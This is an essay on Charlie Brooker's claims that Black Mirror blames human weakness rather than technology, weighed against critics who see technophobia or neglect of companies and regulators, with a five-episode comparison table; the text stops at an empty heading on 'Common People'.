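# Charlie Brooker on Black Mirror, Technology and Human Weakness

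## What Brooker says the series is about

Charlie Brooker is an English television writer and satirist, best known as the creator of *Black Mirror*. He told the American radio network WPR that he began as a cartoonist, and in the 1990s he reviewed video games. In 2000 he launched TVGoHome, a website of invented television listings. He told Perry (2016), in *I visited the Black Mirror set to ask Charlie Brooker*, that he had tried the same joke at about sixteen for the comic *Oink*. The site led to work at the *Guardian*, where, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Black Mirror*, his columns ran until 2013. He also co-wrote the comedy *Nathan Barley* (2005), wrote *Dead Set* (2008), in which zombies besiege the *Big Brother* house, and presented satirical review shows for the BBC. The producer Annabel Jones first worked with him on *Dead Set* and later made *Black Mirror* with him.

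*Black Mirror* is an anthology in which almost every episode tells a separate story with its own characters, usually in a near future where some invention has become part of ordinary life. Brooker modelled it on *The Twilight Zone*, an American series that used the supernatural to explore Cold War anxieties. Channel 4 showed the first three episodes in Britain in December 2011, a second series in 2013 and a Christmas special in 2014. Netflix then took over the programme, releasing the third series in October 2016 and the seventh in April 2025. According to *Black Mirror season 8 gets major production update* (Cormack, 2026), an eighth was filming in the UK by August 2026, with no release date. The title refers to a switched-off screen, though Brooker has said it is also the name of a song.

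Brooker has always denied that Black Mirror is an attack on technology, although many viewers see it as one. He usually answers that people cause the damage in its stories. Since 2011 he has put this in several ways, some much stronger than others, so the wording and date of each statement matter.

### The statements, 2011 to 2026

Before the first episode went out, Brooker said in Channel 4's *Black Mirror*, a press interview to launch the series, that "the broad theme is that technology is helping people mess themselves up". Chortle published the same interview on 7 November 2011 as *You'd have to be quite psychotic to get that angry about TV*. When the interviewer suggested that these were cautionary tales, Brooker half agreed ("Kind of"), then said that they were above all entertainment and satire and did not moralise about technology. In this early version people do the damage, but the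 word "helping" implies that technology contributes.

Brooker's best-known line on the subject, "The villain is never technology", dates from 2014 and probably comes from a Channel 4 promotional clip. SlashFilm's *Why Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker Doesn't Think Technology Is A Problem* gives a full wording without naming the interview, and prints it next to a remark about switched-off screens. Marie Claire's *We've just found out why the show Black Mirror is actually called* quotes the same remark as something Brooker told Channel 4 in 2014. A web page about him, *Charlie Brooker, Black Mirror writer*, cites a Channel 4 Entertainment video from that year called "Creator Charlie Brooker Explains...". In the same answer as the line about villains, Brooker complained that evil geniuses in science fiction bored him. He could relate better to a man who "gets obsessed with a gadget, and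 then it gradually ruins his life", where "it" could mean either the gadget or the obsession.

Early in 2015, soon after the series reached American Netflix, Brooker gave two public-radio interviews in the United States. In the transcript of one, WNYC Studios' *A Paranoid Reflection Of Our Digital Age*, he tells Brooke Gladstone, the host of *On the Media*, that technology isn't the villain. She objects ("Come on!"), and he falls back on a parody of the gun lobby's slogan: phones don't kill people, people do. He then says seriously that his characters walk into traps of their own making because of "a failing, or a weakness, or just human nature".

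The example he discussed with her was "The Entire History of You", an episode in which people can replay everything they have ever seen. A jealous husband searches his recordings for proof that his wife has been unfaithful and ends up weeping and alone. Brooker blamed the man's character. He thought the marriage would probably have failed anyway, and that the technology perhaps let the husband hasten it. He used the husband again in 2023 to illustrate his outlook, though Jesse Armstrong wrote the episode.

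In the second radio interview, for the arts programme *Studio 360*, broadcast on 5 February 2015, Brooker said the trouble comes from "weak people using powerful tools" (The World, 2015).

In an interview Mr Porter published in October 2016, the day before Netflix released the third series, Brooker said that "technology is never the villain in our stories" and that the writers use it in place of magic. He said the stories are about human dramas and strange dilemmas. He had already given Perry a longer version on set, while the third series was being shot. He said then that *Black Mirror* was not originally meant to be technological. Ideas tended to begin as a "what if?", he said, and a gadget was simply a way to make something impossible happen, as a spell or a ghost would have been in *The Twilight Zone*.

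In an interview about the fourth series from around New Year 2018, the Bangkok Post printed the statement that technology, like all tools, is neutral, and that some human weakness always turns it to harm. This appears to be the interviewer's prompt, though a reader could easily credit it to Brooker. The reply comes from Jones, who talks about something else.

In *Charlie Brooker interview*, Shepherd (2019) suggested that an episode about a pop star's robot double might be a warning about the future. "Our stories are not warnings," Brooker replied. He called technological progress inevitable and said that he and Jones thought more about the human characters and were both quite optimistic. He hoped the spread of false news online would prove to be a passing stage, like the disruption he assumed had followed the printing press.

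Brooker made several similar remarks in June 2023, when he was promoting the sixth series and plainly tired of hearing the show summed up as "technology is bad". He told The Irish Times, in *Charlie Brooker on hitting the reset button*, that generally "it's a weak human who messes things up", not an inherently evil device. He said nearly the same thing in *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker Wants to Break the Content Machine* (Katwala, 2023), with "weak and flawed" for "weak", and added that he was "generally pro-technology". In both interviews he allowed one exception, "Metalhead", the episode with the killer robot dogs.

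Brooker gave his most complete statement of what the series is about on 10 April 2025, the day Netflix released the seventh series. He told A Martínez of NPR, in Michigan Public's *'Black Mirror' creator pulls from reality in dystopian season 7, out now*, that in almost all the episodes the problems start when a person misuses something, fails to think through the consequences, or acts out of fear, jealousy or weakness, "whereas the technology itself is a neutral tool". At a promotional event that Netflix filmed for the same release, he said the programme presents desirable-looking technology and shows "people messing it up on their own". Later that year he was a little more guarded, telling Awards Focus that the technology is "usually neutral" but also "powerful and seductive", and that everything depends on how people use it.

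Brooker did not return to the subject in his main interview of early 2026. Glassman (2026), in *Charlie Brooker Reveals Black Mirror Will Return*, asked him about casting, tone and fans' habit of ranking episodes. His 2025 interviews are still the fullest guide to his current view.

### Three claims in one answer

Brooker tends to combine three claims, and he makes all of them within a few minutes in the NPR interview. He says that the stories are about people and their failings, that technology is neutral, and that the show is a form of entertaining worry and not intended as a warning. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

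Most of the record supports the first. The remarks about "helping people mess themselves up", the human dramas of 2016, the human characters of 2019 and the weak human of 2023 all describe what happens in the plots and what interests the writers. Anyone can check a claim of this kind by watching the episodes, but it leaves unclear whose weakness Brooker means. He could mean only the faults of the person using the device, such as the jealous husband, or also those of the people who design, sell, price and regulate it. His examples mostly fit the narrower reading, though the word "human" doesn't require it.

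The second claim, the neutral-tool claim, reaches beyond television. It holds that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that harm comes from how people use it. Brooker's support for this claim is thinner and more recent than his reputation suggests. He hinted at it in his 2015 joke about phones, but the word "neutral" can be securely attributed to him only in 2025, seven years after the Bangkok Post's interviewer had suggested it. "Never the villain" is a much weaker claim, because a villain has intentions and a phone has none. A phone may still influence nearly everyone who uses it in the same way. "Weak people using powerful tools" falls somewhere between the two claims, since a tool's power is a fact about the tool.

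Brooker himself gave a small counterexample in the same conversation with NPR. He had bought an Amazon Alexa device with a screen, and it worked well as a household intercom and photo frame until it began to show adverts that he could not switch off. He said he had not realised he was buying a billboard for his house. Amazon changed what the product did after he had paid for it, and the story involves no weakness or misuse on his part.

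Brooker's statements from 2014 to 2025 consistently support the third claim. In the Channel 4 remarks he called the show "more worried than it is attempting to warn anyone". A year later, in Television Academy's *A Twilight Zone for the 21st Century* (2015), he said that it was not a warning and did not go about "disapproving and frowning". In 2025 he told the *Hollywood Reporter*, "It's me worrying out loud", a line McMillan quotes in *Netflix's Black Mirror really isn't the show audiences think it is*. He told NPR that he was not trying to influence policy and preferred to leave any lesson to the viewer. In VICE's *We Spoke to Charlie Brooker About 'Black Mirror'* (2016), he said it would be arrogant to assume he could change people's minds with a piece of fiction.

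Brooker is the best source on his own intentions, but a writer can worry aloud and warn his audience at the same time. Brooker came close to acknowledging this with his "Kind of" in 2011, and again in 2025, when he told NPR that the show often depicts "cautionary uses of technology". The third claim also does not support the second, because a story with no message could still show a harmful machine.

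### Gadgets the viewer should want

When interviewers press him, Brooker often points to his own tastes. "I'm a dweeby person," he told Gladstone, adding that he loved gadgets and used to review games. He told Mr Porter that when he finishes writing a scene he rewards himself with fifteen minutes of the shooting game *Doom*. He has said for years that making *Black Mirror* would be a terrible job for anyone who hated technology, including in the Bangkok Post interview and at least twice in April 2025. His reason is that much of the work amounts to product design, because the team has to invent devices, give them screens and buttons, and make them look as if they function. Brooker told Perry that he gets "very nerdy" about the typeface on the phones. He told HuffPost that the designers who built a touch-screen easel for an episode in the second series wanted to copyright it.

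One of the bleakest early episodes grew out of this enthusiasm. Konnie Huq, a television presenter and Brooker's wife, watched him with his iPad and teased him that he would be happy in a room where every wall worked like one. They turned the joke into "Fifteen Million Merits", in which people live in cells lined with screens and can escape a life of physical drudgery only through a talent show. Brooker said "Oh God yeah" when Channel 4's interviewer asked whether he wanted to take part of the set home and sleep in it.

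All this is good evidence that Brooker is not technophobic, in the sense of fearing or disliking technology itself rather than particular uses of it. It is weaker evidence about the programme, since a man who loves gadgets can write a story that makes other people afraid of them. It does not settle whether technology is a neutral tool, because being fond of technology does not qualify someone to judge whether it is harmless.

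The same fondness explains a working rule of the series, that viewers should want the devices it invents. Brooker told NPR that in a really good episode, viewers should see the value of the technology and "sort of wish it existed". He had already predicted in 2011 that a geeky viewer would envy the room of screens at first and start to have doubts as the episode went on. Jessica Rhoades, an executive producer on the later series, told the Netflix audience that every episode has a moment when the viewer would love to own the technology.

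Jones's version, in the Bangkok Post, is about plausibility, whereas Brooker's test is whether the viewer personally feels the pull. She said the device must be "seductive or of use to you" because otherwise the world of the story is not credible. People don't let a machine into their homes or their heads without some reason, so the writers have to supply one before they explore what could go wrong.

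In both versions the rule helps his case about people. If nobody would want the device, only someone foolish or coerced would use it, and the blame would fall on whoever built it. When the appeal is obvious, using the device looks like a choice, and the character is responsible for what follows. But the designers also created that appeal. In "Be Right Back" a widowed woman, Martha, talks to software that imitates her dead partner. Brooker seemed to see such a service as more than a neutral tool when he told Gladstone that it would be "too tempting" to leave alone, and that after Martha's first attempt "the hooks are in".

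### The worrier

Brooker calls himself a habitual worrier about as often as he mentions his love of gadgets, and he sees no conflict between the two. He told Mr Porter that worrying was his "other hobby". He told the Television Academy that he liked "tech and gizmos and gadgets" but was also "a neurotic worrier", and that the programme tends to reflect his worrying side. He compared the powers that technology has given people to new limbs that they are still learning to control, but that are so useful it would be crazy to cut them off.

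Much of Brooker's worry has nothing to do with gadgets. While discussing the American election, he told Perry that he was "nothing if not a worrier". He told VICE's interviewer that he worried about everything, including the tea in front of him and the spoon that might gouge his eye out. But he also traced the mood of *Black Mirror* to the early 1980s, when he was a child who expected to die in a nuclear war, "as a result of technology and progress". He said that he worried for his children about nuclear missiles in silos, and not much about virtual-reality headsets. Of everything he has said about where the series comes from, his account of this childhood fear is the hardest to reconcile with the theory that people are weak and tools are blameless, because he feared what the weapons could do.

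Brooker gave his most exact account of the worrying in 2023, when he told Katwala that he had read about "red teams", groups inside technology companies that imagine how someone might misuse a new product, such as a tracking tag that a stalker could plant on a victim. "That is often what I'm doing," he said. The comparison fits his emphasis on misuse, but it fits less well with his insistence that he isn't warning anybody, since companies set up red teams to be warned.

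Some of his audience have taken the series as a warning anyway. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, has a web page about *Black Mirror* called *A cautionary tale of tech innovation*. It opens with Brooker's words from another 2023 interview, in which he says he loves technology and computers but is "a natural worrier" about misuse and unintended consequences.

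## The critics who see a fear of technology

Critics who accuse *Black Mirror* of technophobia can point to its plots without having to show that Brooker dislikes technology. A typical episode introduces an attractive new device, then follows someone whose life falls apart after using it. By 2025 viewers could have seen variations on this plot across seven series and 33 episodes. Even KQED's *In Season 4 of Black Mirror, Power Corrupts but Love Still Matters*, a friendly account that treats the programme as a study of power, says that the show's imagined inventions usually end in disaster.

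A script can blame the jealous husband and still leave the viewer uneasy about the memory implant, because the viewer sees the implant before the misery. After thirty stories, many built this way, people may expect misery from any clever new gadget, whoever was at fault in the plot. Brooker's rule that viewers should want the devices makes this worse, because viewers learn to distrust whatever looks useful. The stories also leave out most of the people who use the devices. /Film's *Black Mirror's Creators See An Overarching Optimism In Their Show* defends the series by pointing to "Crocodile", in which a machine that reads people's memories seems to do society considerable good. But the episode follows one investigation, which ends in several murders, and never shows the people the machine has helped.

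### The joke about phones

The best-known version of the charge is a joke from a satirical piece that Mallory Ortberg, now Daniel Lavery, wrote for the website The Toast. The piece offered parody plots for future episodes, including "what if phones, but too much". The line soon circulated without the piece, and Gorton (2019), in *Charlie Brooker*, remembered it as a deleted tweet. By then the Portland Mercury had used it as a plain description of the show's premise. It is a weak argument, because almost any story sounds trivial when summarised this way. *Othello*, for example, would become "what if jealousy, but too much". The joke stuck because it kept the device and left out the people, who Brooker says are what matters.

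Brooker answered it in a Reddit question session in October 2016. *Let's Get Unsettled With An AMA From the Showrunners of 'Black Mirror'* (Smith, 2016) reproduced the exchange. A user asked why the entire series was based on that premise. Brooker replied that the line appears in the episode "Hated in the Nation", and that the people who found the show grumpy were the grumpy ones. He added that Jones had just said "really?" as he typed.

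Brooker started "Playtest" from an augmented-reality version of the arcade game Whac-A-Mole that speeds up until the player goes mad. He later added the final twist, and said that Ortberg's joke partly inspired it. Darren Mooney overstates the connection in The Escapist's *Black Mirror Isn't 'What If Phones, but Too Much'* when he says Brooker has acknowledged writing the whole episode in response to the joke.

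In the finished episode, Cooper, an American traveller who has run out of money, takes a paid job testing a horror game that runs on an implant in his neck. A staff member turns off his phone, but he secretly turns it back on to photograph the equipment, and his mother rings. Den of Geek's *How Black Mirror Embraced Its Horror Potential with Playtest* explains that the signal fries the implant. Cooper dies in 0.04 seconds, and most of what the viewer has seen took place in his head. Brooker worried that this was too funny, then decided in the edit that it was horrifying.

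In *Black Mirror Has a Bleak View of Technology, Humanity…and Its Audience*, Valentine (2016) compared "Playtest" to the work of Fredric Wertham, the psychiatrist who campaigned against comic books in the 1950s, and took the episode's closing joke as a sermon urging viewers to drop the controller and call their mothers. Brooker later found that viewers misunderstood this ending more often than any other.

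### Simple messages

Valentine's essay first appeared in VICE on 25 October 2016, four days after Netflix released the third series. Slate's *Recently in Black Mirror* lists another attack under the same date, Kathryn VanArendonk's "The Case Against Black Mirror" in Vulture.

VanArendonk granted that the programme was clever but complained, in passages that On Pirate Satellite's *Reflections From A Black Mirror* quotes, that its elaborate premises kept leading to the simplest and most alarmist conclusion: mobile phones are bad, reality shows are bad, social media is really bad. She compared this to stepping through the wardrobe into Narnia and finding only a note explaining the allegory about Jesus. She also thought the simplicity almost excused the audience, because technology plays a far more complicated part in people's lives than "phones are bad".

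The blog's reply is close to Brooker's own view. It argues that social media doesn't make people cruel, but gives them enough anonymity to feel safe doing what they already wanted to do, and that people build such tools to serve existing desires. This fairly answers the charge that the series blames machines, but is a weaker answer to the charge of simplicity, since the message that people are cruel and phones help them be cruel is hardly subtler. The reply also concedes that technology changes how people behave, even if it doesn't change their desires.

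Venkatesh Rao had made a fuller version of this defence around New Year 2015, in Ribbonfarm's *Black Mirror as Hell-Is-Other-People Futurism*. He argued that other people create the terrible choices in the stories. In "The National Anthem", for example, a kidnapper forces the prime minister to choose between his own dignity and a hostage's life. New technology gives people more ways to put each other in such positions, so Rao called the series a contest of humans against humans that technology speeds up. He credited the series with avoiding stories like *The Terminator*, in which people fight machines.

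But Rao also found a pessimism about technology that this reading doesn't answer. He wrote that whatever the characters choose, the outcome is worse than if they had never had to choose. A viewer could agree that people are to blame in every episode and still conclude that the inventions should never have been released. This is a better case against the series than Ortberg's joke, and Rao liked the programme. He also thought this pessimism was untrue to life, because people adapt to new technology by dropping old taboos, and he expected many of today's taboos to look strange in fifty years. /Film replies that societies in the series do adjust. By the time of "Black Museum", governments have long since banned some of the nastier devices on display, although the viewer only hears about the bans but is shown the suffering.

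Valentine wrote that *Black Mirror* was "already certain technology is dangerous", but she objected more to how little its audience was expected to know. She treated horror as an experiment in empathy that works only if viewers come to understand something they hadn't considered. "Nosedive" is set in a society where people rate every encounter and the scores decide who keeps a job. Valentine thought it could surprise only someone new to the subject. It left out the catcallers and sexist bosses who would surely mark women down, so in that respect the supposed dystopia looked better than real life. The criticism is awkward for Brooker because catcallers and sexist bosses are good examples of the human failings he says he writes about.

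Splice Today's *The Mediocrity of Black Mirror* (2018) made the harshest accusation, calling most episodes "high concept moral panic", meaning exaggerated public alarm presented as science fiction. The reviewer's example was "Arkangel", in which a single mother, Marie, has an implant put in her daughter's head so that she can track the girl, see through her eyes and blur out anything upsetting. The blurring stops the child from seeing her grandfather while he is having a heart attack. As a teenager she turns to sex and drugs, and finally to violence.

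The reviewer, who had his own house key at seven, broadly agreed that parents should leave children alone more, but he found "Arkangel" smug and unconvincing. A magazine article on the same theme would have to examine whether children really have less time to themselves, whether that harms them, and whether mothers or the police are responsible. A drama can skip the statistics if its characters are convincing, but he found only stock figures. "Arkangel" is an odd example of a fear of technology, though, because Marie's own fear does much of the damage. If the episode is a moral panic, the panic is about anxious parents, and the reviewer himself called it "parental shaming".

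Harris (2016) had already defended the moralising in *In defence of Black Mirror*, an essay for the Australian magazine Overland. She argued that science fiction enlarges a small part of the present, as *Brave New World* did with reproductive technology and social class, so critics who call an episode exaggerated are only describing the genre. She preferred to call the series "sceptical" rather than "cynical". She accepted that it was moralistic, and thought somebody ought to judge the very rich entrepreneurs who were making decisions with large consequences.

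Brooker might not welcome all of this support. Harris praises the series for issuing a warning, but Brooker says it doesn't do that. She also says it targets the rush towards corporate gadgets and their unexamined side effects rather than humanity, which is nearly the opposite of his account.

### "Smithereens"

The A.V. Club's reviewer had always wanted to argue with Ortberg's joke, and conceded the point only when the fifth series arrived in 2019. The review, *Black Mirror steers into a skid, with mixed results*, is about "Smithereens", an episode with no invented gadget. Chris, a driver for a ride-hailing app, kidnaps an intern from a social media company so that he can speak to its founder, Billy Bauer. When he gets Bauer on the phone, he explains that his fiancée died in a car crash. Everyone blamed a drunk driver, but Chris had been at the wheel and had glanced at a notification just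 before the crash. Bauer agrees that the product is addictive and says that the money people kept demanding more engagement.

The reviewer found this stale, and more disappointing because the episode had spent most of an hour building up to the most obvious explanation. He then considered a kinder reading, in which Chris, Bauer and a bereaved mother who wants the password to her daughter's account may all be desperate for one thing to blame. Chris could just as easily have been fiddling with the radio. During the closing credits, people look at their phones and get on with their day, including a driver who only gets honked at by the car behind. The reviewer couldn't decide between the two readings, and thought the second, if intended, "needed to be louder".

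The people who made the episode didn't settle the matter either. Andrew Scott, who plays Chris, told Gorton that it was about how vulnerable people are to a simple mistake, and that a person can blame himself or the powers that be. Jones said such products are "designed to be addictive". Brooker said he now reached for his phone on autopilot, much as he used to reach for a cigarette first thing in the morning. His comparison doesn't fit the idea of a neutral tool, since cigarettes harm even careful smokers. Still, a viewer could worry about an app that holds people's attention too well without fearing technology in general.

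### Episodes that break the pattern

"San Junipero", from the third series, is the usual counterexample. Two women, Yorkie and Kelly, fall in love in a simulated seaside town where the dying can visit and the dead can live on, and they end up there together. Valentine thought it was the only episode that season in which technology had any upsides. She called its virtual afterlife "a tool, not a dictator", a description Brooker might have used himself. /Film points out that in the 2014 special "White Christmas", people use the same ability to put a mind into a computer with great cruelty. Together, the two episodes are some of the best evidence from the show that technology is a neutral tool, because similar technology leads to opposite results when people use it for different purposes.

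The critics' surprise at a hopeful episode suggests that they found the others bleak. The A.V. Club's *In its third season, Black Mirror finds its most shocking twist* identifies the twist as hope. MTV's *'Black Mirror' Season 3* called "San Junipero" a favourite and the least typical episode so far. A columnist in HiLobrow's *All My Stars (43)* was so moved by it that she tried several others, but found "the same kind of wry finger-wagging as before". Brooker's motive seems to have been partly technical. According to Popverse's *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker recalls challenging himself to dive into new territory*, he thought too many bleak endings would make the programme predictable. Happy endings and kinder uses of technology became more common in later series, so the charge of technophobia fits the Channel 4 years best.

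Tired of the "tech is bad" label, Brooker made a conscious decision in 2023 to "slightly upend what the show is", as he put it in GamesRadar+'s *Charlie Brooker doesn't want Black Mirror to be known*. He began work on the sixth series with "Demon 79", which he wrote with Bisha K. Ali and thought of as a "Red Mirror", a companion to the main programme. Nida, a shoe-shop assistant in the late 1970s, accidentally frees a demon and learns that she must kill three people to stop the world from ending. Her television is the only notable gadget. Mooney observes that two more of the five episodes take place before the iPhone, and that one of them, "Mazey Day", is about a photographer and a werewolf.

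This was a good test of Brooker's claim that gadgets are just a way to make impossible things happen. If that is all they do, a demon should work equally well, but for some viewers it didn't. Splice Today's *The Future Is Now* complained that "Demon 79" had moved too far from earlier episodes to feel like authentic *Black Mirror*. The show's reputation for fearing technology also survived. When the seventh series came out in 2025, The Ringer added an introduction to *Every Episode of 'Black Mirror,' Ranked* (2023), joking that the show was back to remind everyone that technology is about the scariest thing on earth.

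Mooney thinks a lack of empathy connects the whole series, including the episode with the demon. Crowds repeatedly enjoy watching someone suffer, from the public in "The National Anthem" to the visitors in "Black Museum". But he also says that screens act as barriers that make this enjoyment easier, so technology is still part of his explanation.

### What viewers learn

Brooker cannot decide what people learn from an episode, whatever he meant by it. They watch without his commentary and may remember the device and the bad ending. He sometimes jokes in the critics' terms himself. At the Netflix event in 2025, he described a newly unveiled robot horse that looked a little like the killer dogs in "Metalhead". "We made it clear it wasn't a good idea," he said, "and they ignored us."

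There appears to be no good survey or experiment on whether the series makes people dread devices, and the direct evidence is anecdotal. *Black Mirror's New Season Is Excellent and Disturbingly Close to Reality* (The Intercept, 2016) describes watching "Shut Up and Dance" on a laptop. In the episode, a blackmailer films a teenager through his laptop. The reviewer wanted to close the laptop and hide under the bed, but found the programme too good to stop watching. VanArendonk expected only a slight effect, writing that viewers might feel a tiny jolt of depression when they picked up their phones but would go on behaving as before. If she was right, the series is less harmful than the strongest version of the charge implies.

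There is some reason to think fiction affects how people respond to new technology. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), a paper about experiments that place people in mock-ups of future technologies, warns that some participants may bring in context from science fiction they already know. The warning is meant for people designing experiments, and it doesn't establish that *Black Mirror* makes anyone more fearful.

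Researchers could test whether Black Mirror makes viewers fear technology by randomly assigning people to watch either "Arkangel" or a family drama with no gadgets, and questioning them before and some weeks after. They would have to ask about child-tracking implants separately from technology in general, because a parent can become wary of the implant without becoming technophobic. Comparing fans with people who have never seen the programme would tell them little, since viewers choose what to watch and many of the show's admirers are technology enthusiasts.

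## Whether the episodes blame users, devices or companies

Other critics think *Black Mirror* is too easy on the technology industry. They argue that a story about somebody's private weakness tends to leave out the people who invented the device, sold it or allowed it on to the market. These critics can agree with Brooker that the series is about human weakness and object to that focus.

Zachary Loeb, a writer and librarian who studies resistance to technology, made this case at length in a review of the first two series for the journal *boundary 2*. He starts by noting that the episodes concentrate on individuals. "Be Right Back" is mainly about one woman's grief, and "The Entire History of You" is about one man's obsession. He admires the storytelling, and grants that "The Entire History of You" would probably be less disturbing if it stopped to investigate the company behind its memory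 implant, the grain.

But this focus leaves Loeb wondering which company brought the grain to market, who supplies the copy of Martha's dead partner, who keeps the data and who makes the money. Viewers don't see the factories that make the devices either. He wants only some idea of who the people behind these products were and whether they knew the risks, not a Google logo on the implant or a cackling executive.

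Because the makers are out of sight, viewers can learn only from the unhappy user. Loeb compares the programme to a usage manual for future gadgets, with the lesson "don't be like this person". "The Entire History of You" makes that lesson easy to draw because most of the guests at its dinner party get on well with their grains, so a viewer can disapprove of the husband and still want a grain.

Loeb thinks the result is resignation. The characters are consumers who take whatever technology firms sell them, and hardly anyone considers refusing. When a man does rebel, in "Fifteen Million Merits", his protest only strengthens the system he opposes. Loeb worries that viewers will feel equally helpless, even though public hostility had recently helped persuade Google to shelve Glass, its computerised spectacles, at least for a time.

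The earlier steps of this argument are stronger than the last. The makers are mostly absent from the first two series, as anyone can check. But Loeb has no evidence from audiences that this absence makes viewers passive, and his own response as a viewer was to ask who made the grain.

Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist who helped expose the misuse of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, takes almost the opposite view in Peabody Awards' *WDTB Episode 4, Charlie Brooker*, a podcast transcript. She says American regulators fined Facebook $5 billion and still nobody was held to account. She now puts her hopes in storytelling because she thinks fiction like Brooker's lets people picture consequences they would not otherwise foresee. This is one admirer's impression, though she had already tried to hold Facebook to account through journalism.

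### Missing regulators and missing machinery

In 2026 the bioethicist James Hughes and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits devoted an episode of their podcast *Prosthetic Gods* to *Black Mirror*. Hughes is a transhumanist, who favours using technology to enhance human beings, and Eisikovits argues the Luddite side. They write in the show notes that the series rarely shows a legislature, a regulator or "anyone organizing with anybody else". In their account, technology simply arrives in the episodes, and the only moral is about individual failure.

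In the same notes, Hughes and Eisikovits call technology the villain of almost every episode, so they accuse the series of both faults. The two charges are compatible because a device can seem like bad weather if a story never explains where it came from, and the plot is then about somebody coping with it badly. "Rarely" is also accurate, since "Black Museum" mentions government bans and a company's founder talks on the phone in "Smithereens".

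Eruditorum Press' *Capitalist Pig 4*, written before the third series, instead calls Brooker's approach to technology "irksomely non-materialist", meaning he takes little interest in how the things he writes about work. Its example is a *Guardian* column he wrote about German researchers whose software played *Super Mario*. He presented the software as having basic emotions and a painful awareness that it was trapped in a flat world. The critic read the research paper and found only catchy names for the steps in solving the game.

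Brooker more or less admits this in the NPR interview on Michigan Public's site, where he says he doesn't consult scientists or computer experts for fear that they will tell him he has got it all wrong. That makes it harder for him to show which design decision caused the trouble. It needn't stop him from getting the business side right, as he later did in "Common People."

When Jeffrey Jones asked him on the Peabody Awards podcast how his stories challenge the flattering ones that technology firms tell about themselves, Brooker mostly talked about how much he likes technology. He also recalled that the serene people in early iPhone adverts had unnerved him because they reminded him of *Soylent Green*, a film in which an old man watches beautiful scenery while a machine kills him. So he distrusted the sales pitch but didn't mention how the companies behave. Later he said that humans aren't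 usually villains in the series either, just "clumsy".

### What the neutral-tool claim requires

To test whether the harm in a plot comes from how people use a device, as the neutral-tool claim holds, we can imagine replacing the user with somebody sensible and kind while leaving the device, its price and the rules around it unchanged. If the harm disappears, the user made the difference. If it remains, at least part of the cause lies in the design, the terms of sale or the law. Sometimes either a better user or a better design would have prevented the harm, and then both are to blame.

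In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Langdon Winner (1980) explained why some real technologies would fail such a test. He argued that a technology's design may settle who gains and who loses before anyone uses it, and that people who talk only about tools and their uses miss this. He did agree that blaming the hardware looks even sillier than blaming the victims, and that anyone studying a machine should look at the society that produced it.

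Winner's best example is a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only on very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, even though production rose. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Farmers did not have to misuse the machine to cause these losses, and Winner stressed that nobody had plotted against the small growers or the pickers.

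Neglect can have similar effects. Winner pointed to buses and buildings that kept many disabled people out of public life because the designers had never thought about disabled people. In other cases the harm was deliberate. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines at his Chicago factory to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, when the union was gone. Winner's most famous example is his claim that Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep out buses, and with them poor and black passengers, but other scholars later disputed this.

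These cases show that harm doesn't come only from how people use a device. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a device is neither good nor bad in itself, since Winner accepted that a roughly similar machine, built or introduced differently, might have had quite different effects. He made an exception for the atom bomb, the weapon that frightened Brooker as a child. It was Winner's most obvious example of a technology that isn't neutral, because he thought it needed a rigid and authoritarian chain of command under any government.

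NPR's critics, in the commentary that KQED carries, take a position between Brooker's and Winner's. They think technology matters in the series mostly because it gives people power before they have developed any ethical ideas about using it. People may believe they don't spy on their loved ones out of trust, when the real reason is that spying is difficult and they might get caught. A device that makes spying easy shows that they are worse than they thought. On this account the device is an important cause of the harm, but it doesn't have to be bad in itself. The account works best when the person using the device gains the new power.

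### Five episodes

"Human weakness" can mean only the user's weakness (the narrow reading) or also that of the makers, sellers and regulators (the broad reading). The choice of reading matters a good deal in some episodes and hardly at all in others.

| Episode | Device | Who causes the harm | Do design, price or rules contribute? | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Entire History of You" (2011, written by Jesse Armstrong) | Implant that records everything a person sees and hears | Liam, a jealous husband | Somewhat: old affairs stay available to replay | Brooker's, on the narrow reading |
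| "USS Callister" (2017) | Private version of a virtual-reality game, containing conscious copies of real people | Robert Daly, who both built it and plays it | Yes: the copies cannot leave | Brooker's, on the broad reading |
| "Crocodile" (2017) | Recaller, a machine that shows memories on a screen | Mia, who kills to hide earlier crimes | Yes: refusing to take part means a report to the police | Brooker's, with some blame for the rules |
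| "Metalhead" (2017) | Robot dogs that hunt people | The dogs | Yes, though the makers' purpose is unknown | The critics who see technophobia; also Loeb |
| "Common People" (2025) | Artificial brain tissue that runs on a company's servers | Rivermind, the company | Yes: price and terms do most of the harm | Loeb's and Winner's; Brooker's only on the broad reading |

Of the five episodes, "The Entire History of You" best supports Brooker's view. Liam spends the night replaying his wife Ffion's behaviour at dinner, which a less suspicious man wouldn't have done. He also drinks, drives to the house of the man he suspects and attacks him, all of which he could have done without his memory implant, the grain. But the grain lets him make Ffion play back her own memory of the affair. An attacker had also cut the grain out of another woman at the dinner party to steal her memories, though she hadn't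 misused it.

"Crocodile" is less straightforward. Mia helped a friend hide the body of a cyclist he had run over, and fifteen years later she kills the friend to stop him from confessing. She is already a murderer when Shazia, an insurance investigator, brings a Recaller to her house to settle a claim about a self-driving pizza van, which is a proper use of the machine. Shazia tells Mia that she will have to report a refusal to the police, Mia gives in, and both deaths appear on the screen. Mia then kills Shazia, her husband and their baby. A better person would have spared them, but Shazia's family might also have lived if witnesses had been free to refuse. Shazia had made the long drive to Mia's house partly because she hoped for a bonus for finishing the case quickly.

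In "USS Callister" the user and the maker are the same man. Daly, the chief technology officer of a games company, copies his colleagues from their DNA and torments them in a private version of the company's game. A kinder player would stop the torture, but the copies would still be prisoners. When they escape, a firewall locks Daly's controls and traps him in the game. He deserves little sympathy, but the company should have to explain why it sells a game that can trap its players.

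In "Metalhead", viewers cannot blame a user instead of the robot dogs, because the dogs have no visible user. The episode follows Bella as she runs from them after an unexplained collapse of society, and viewers learn nothing about who built them or why.

### "Common People"

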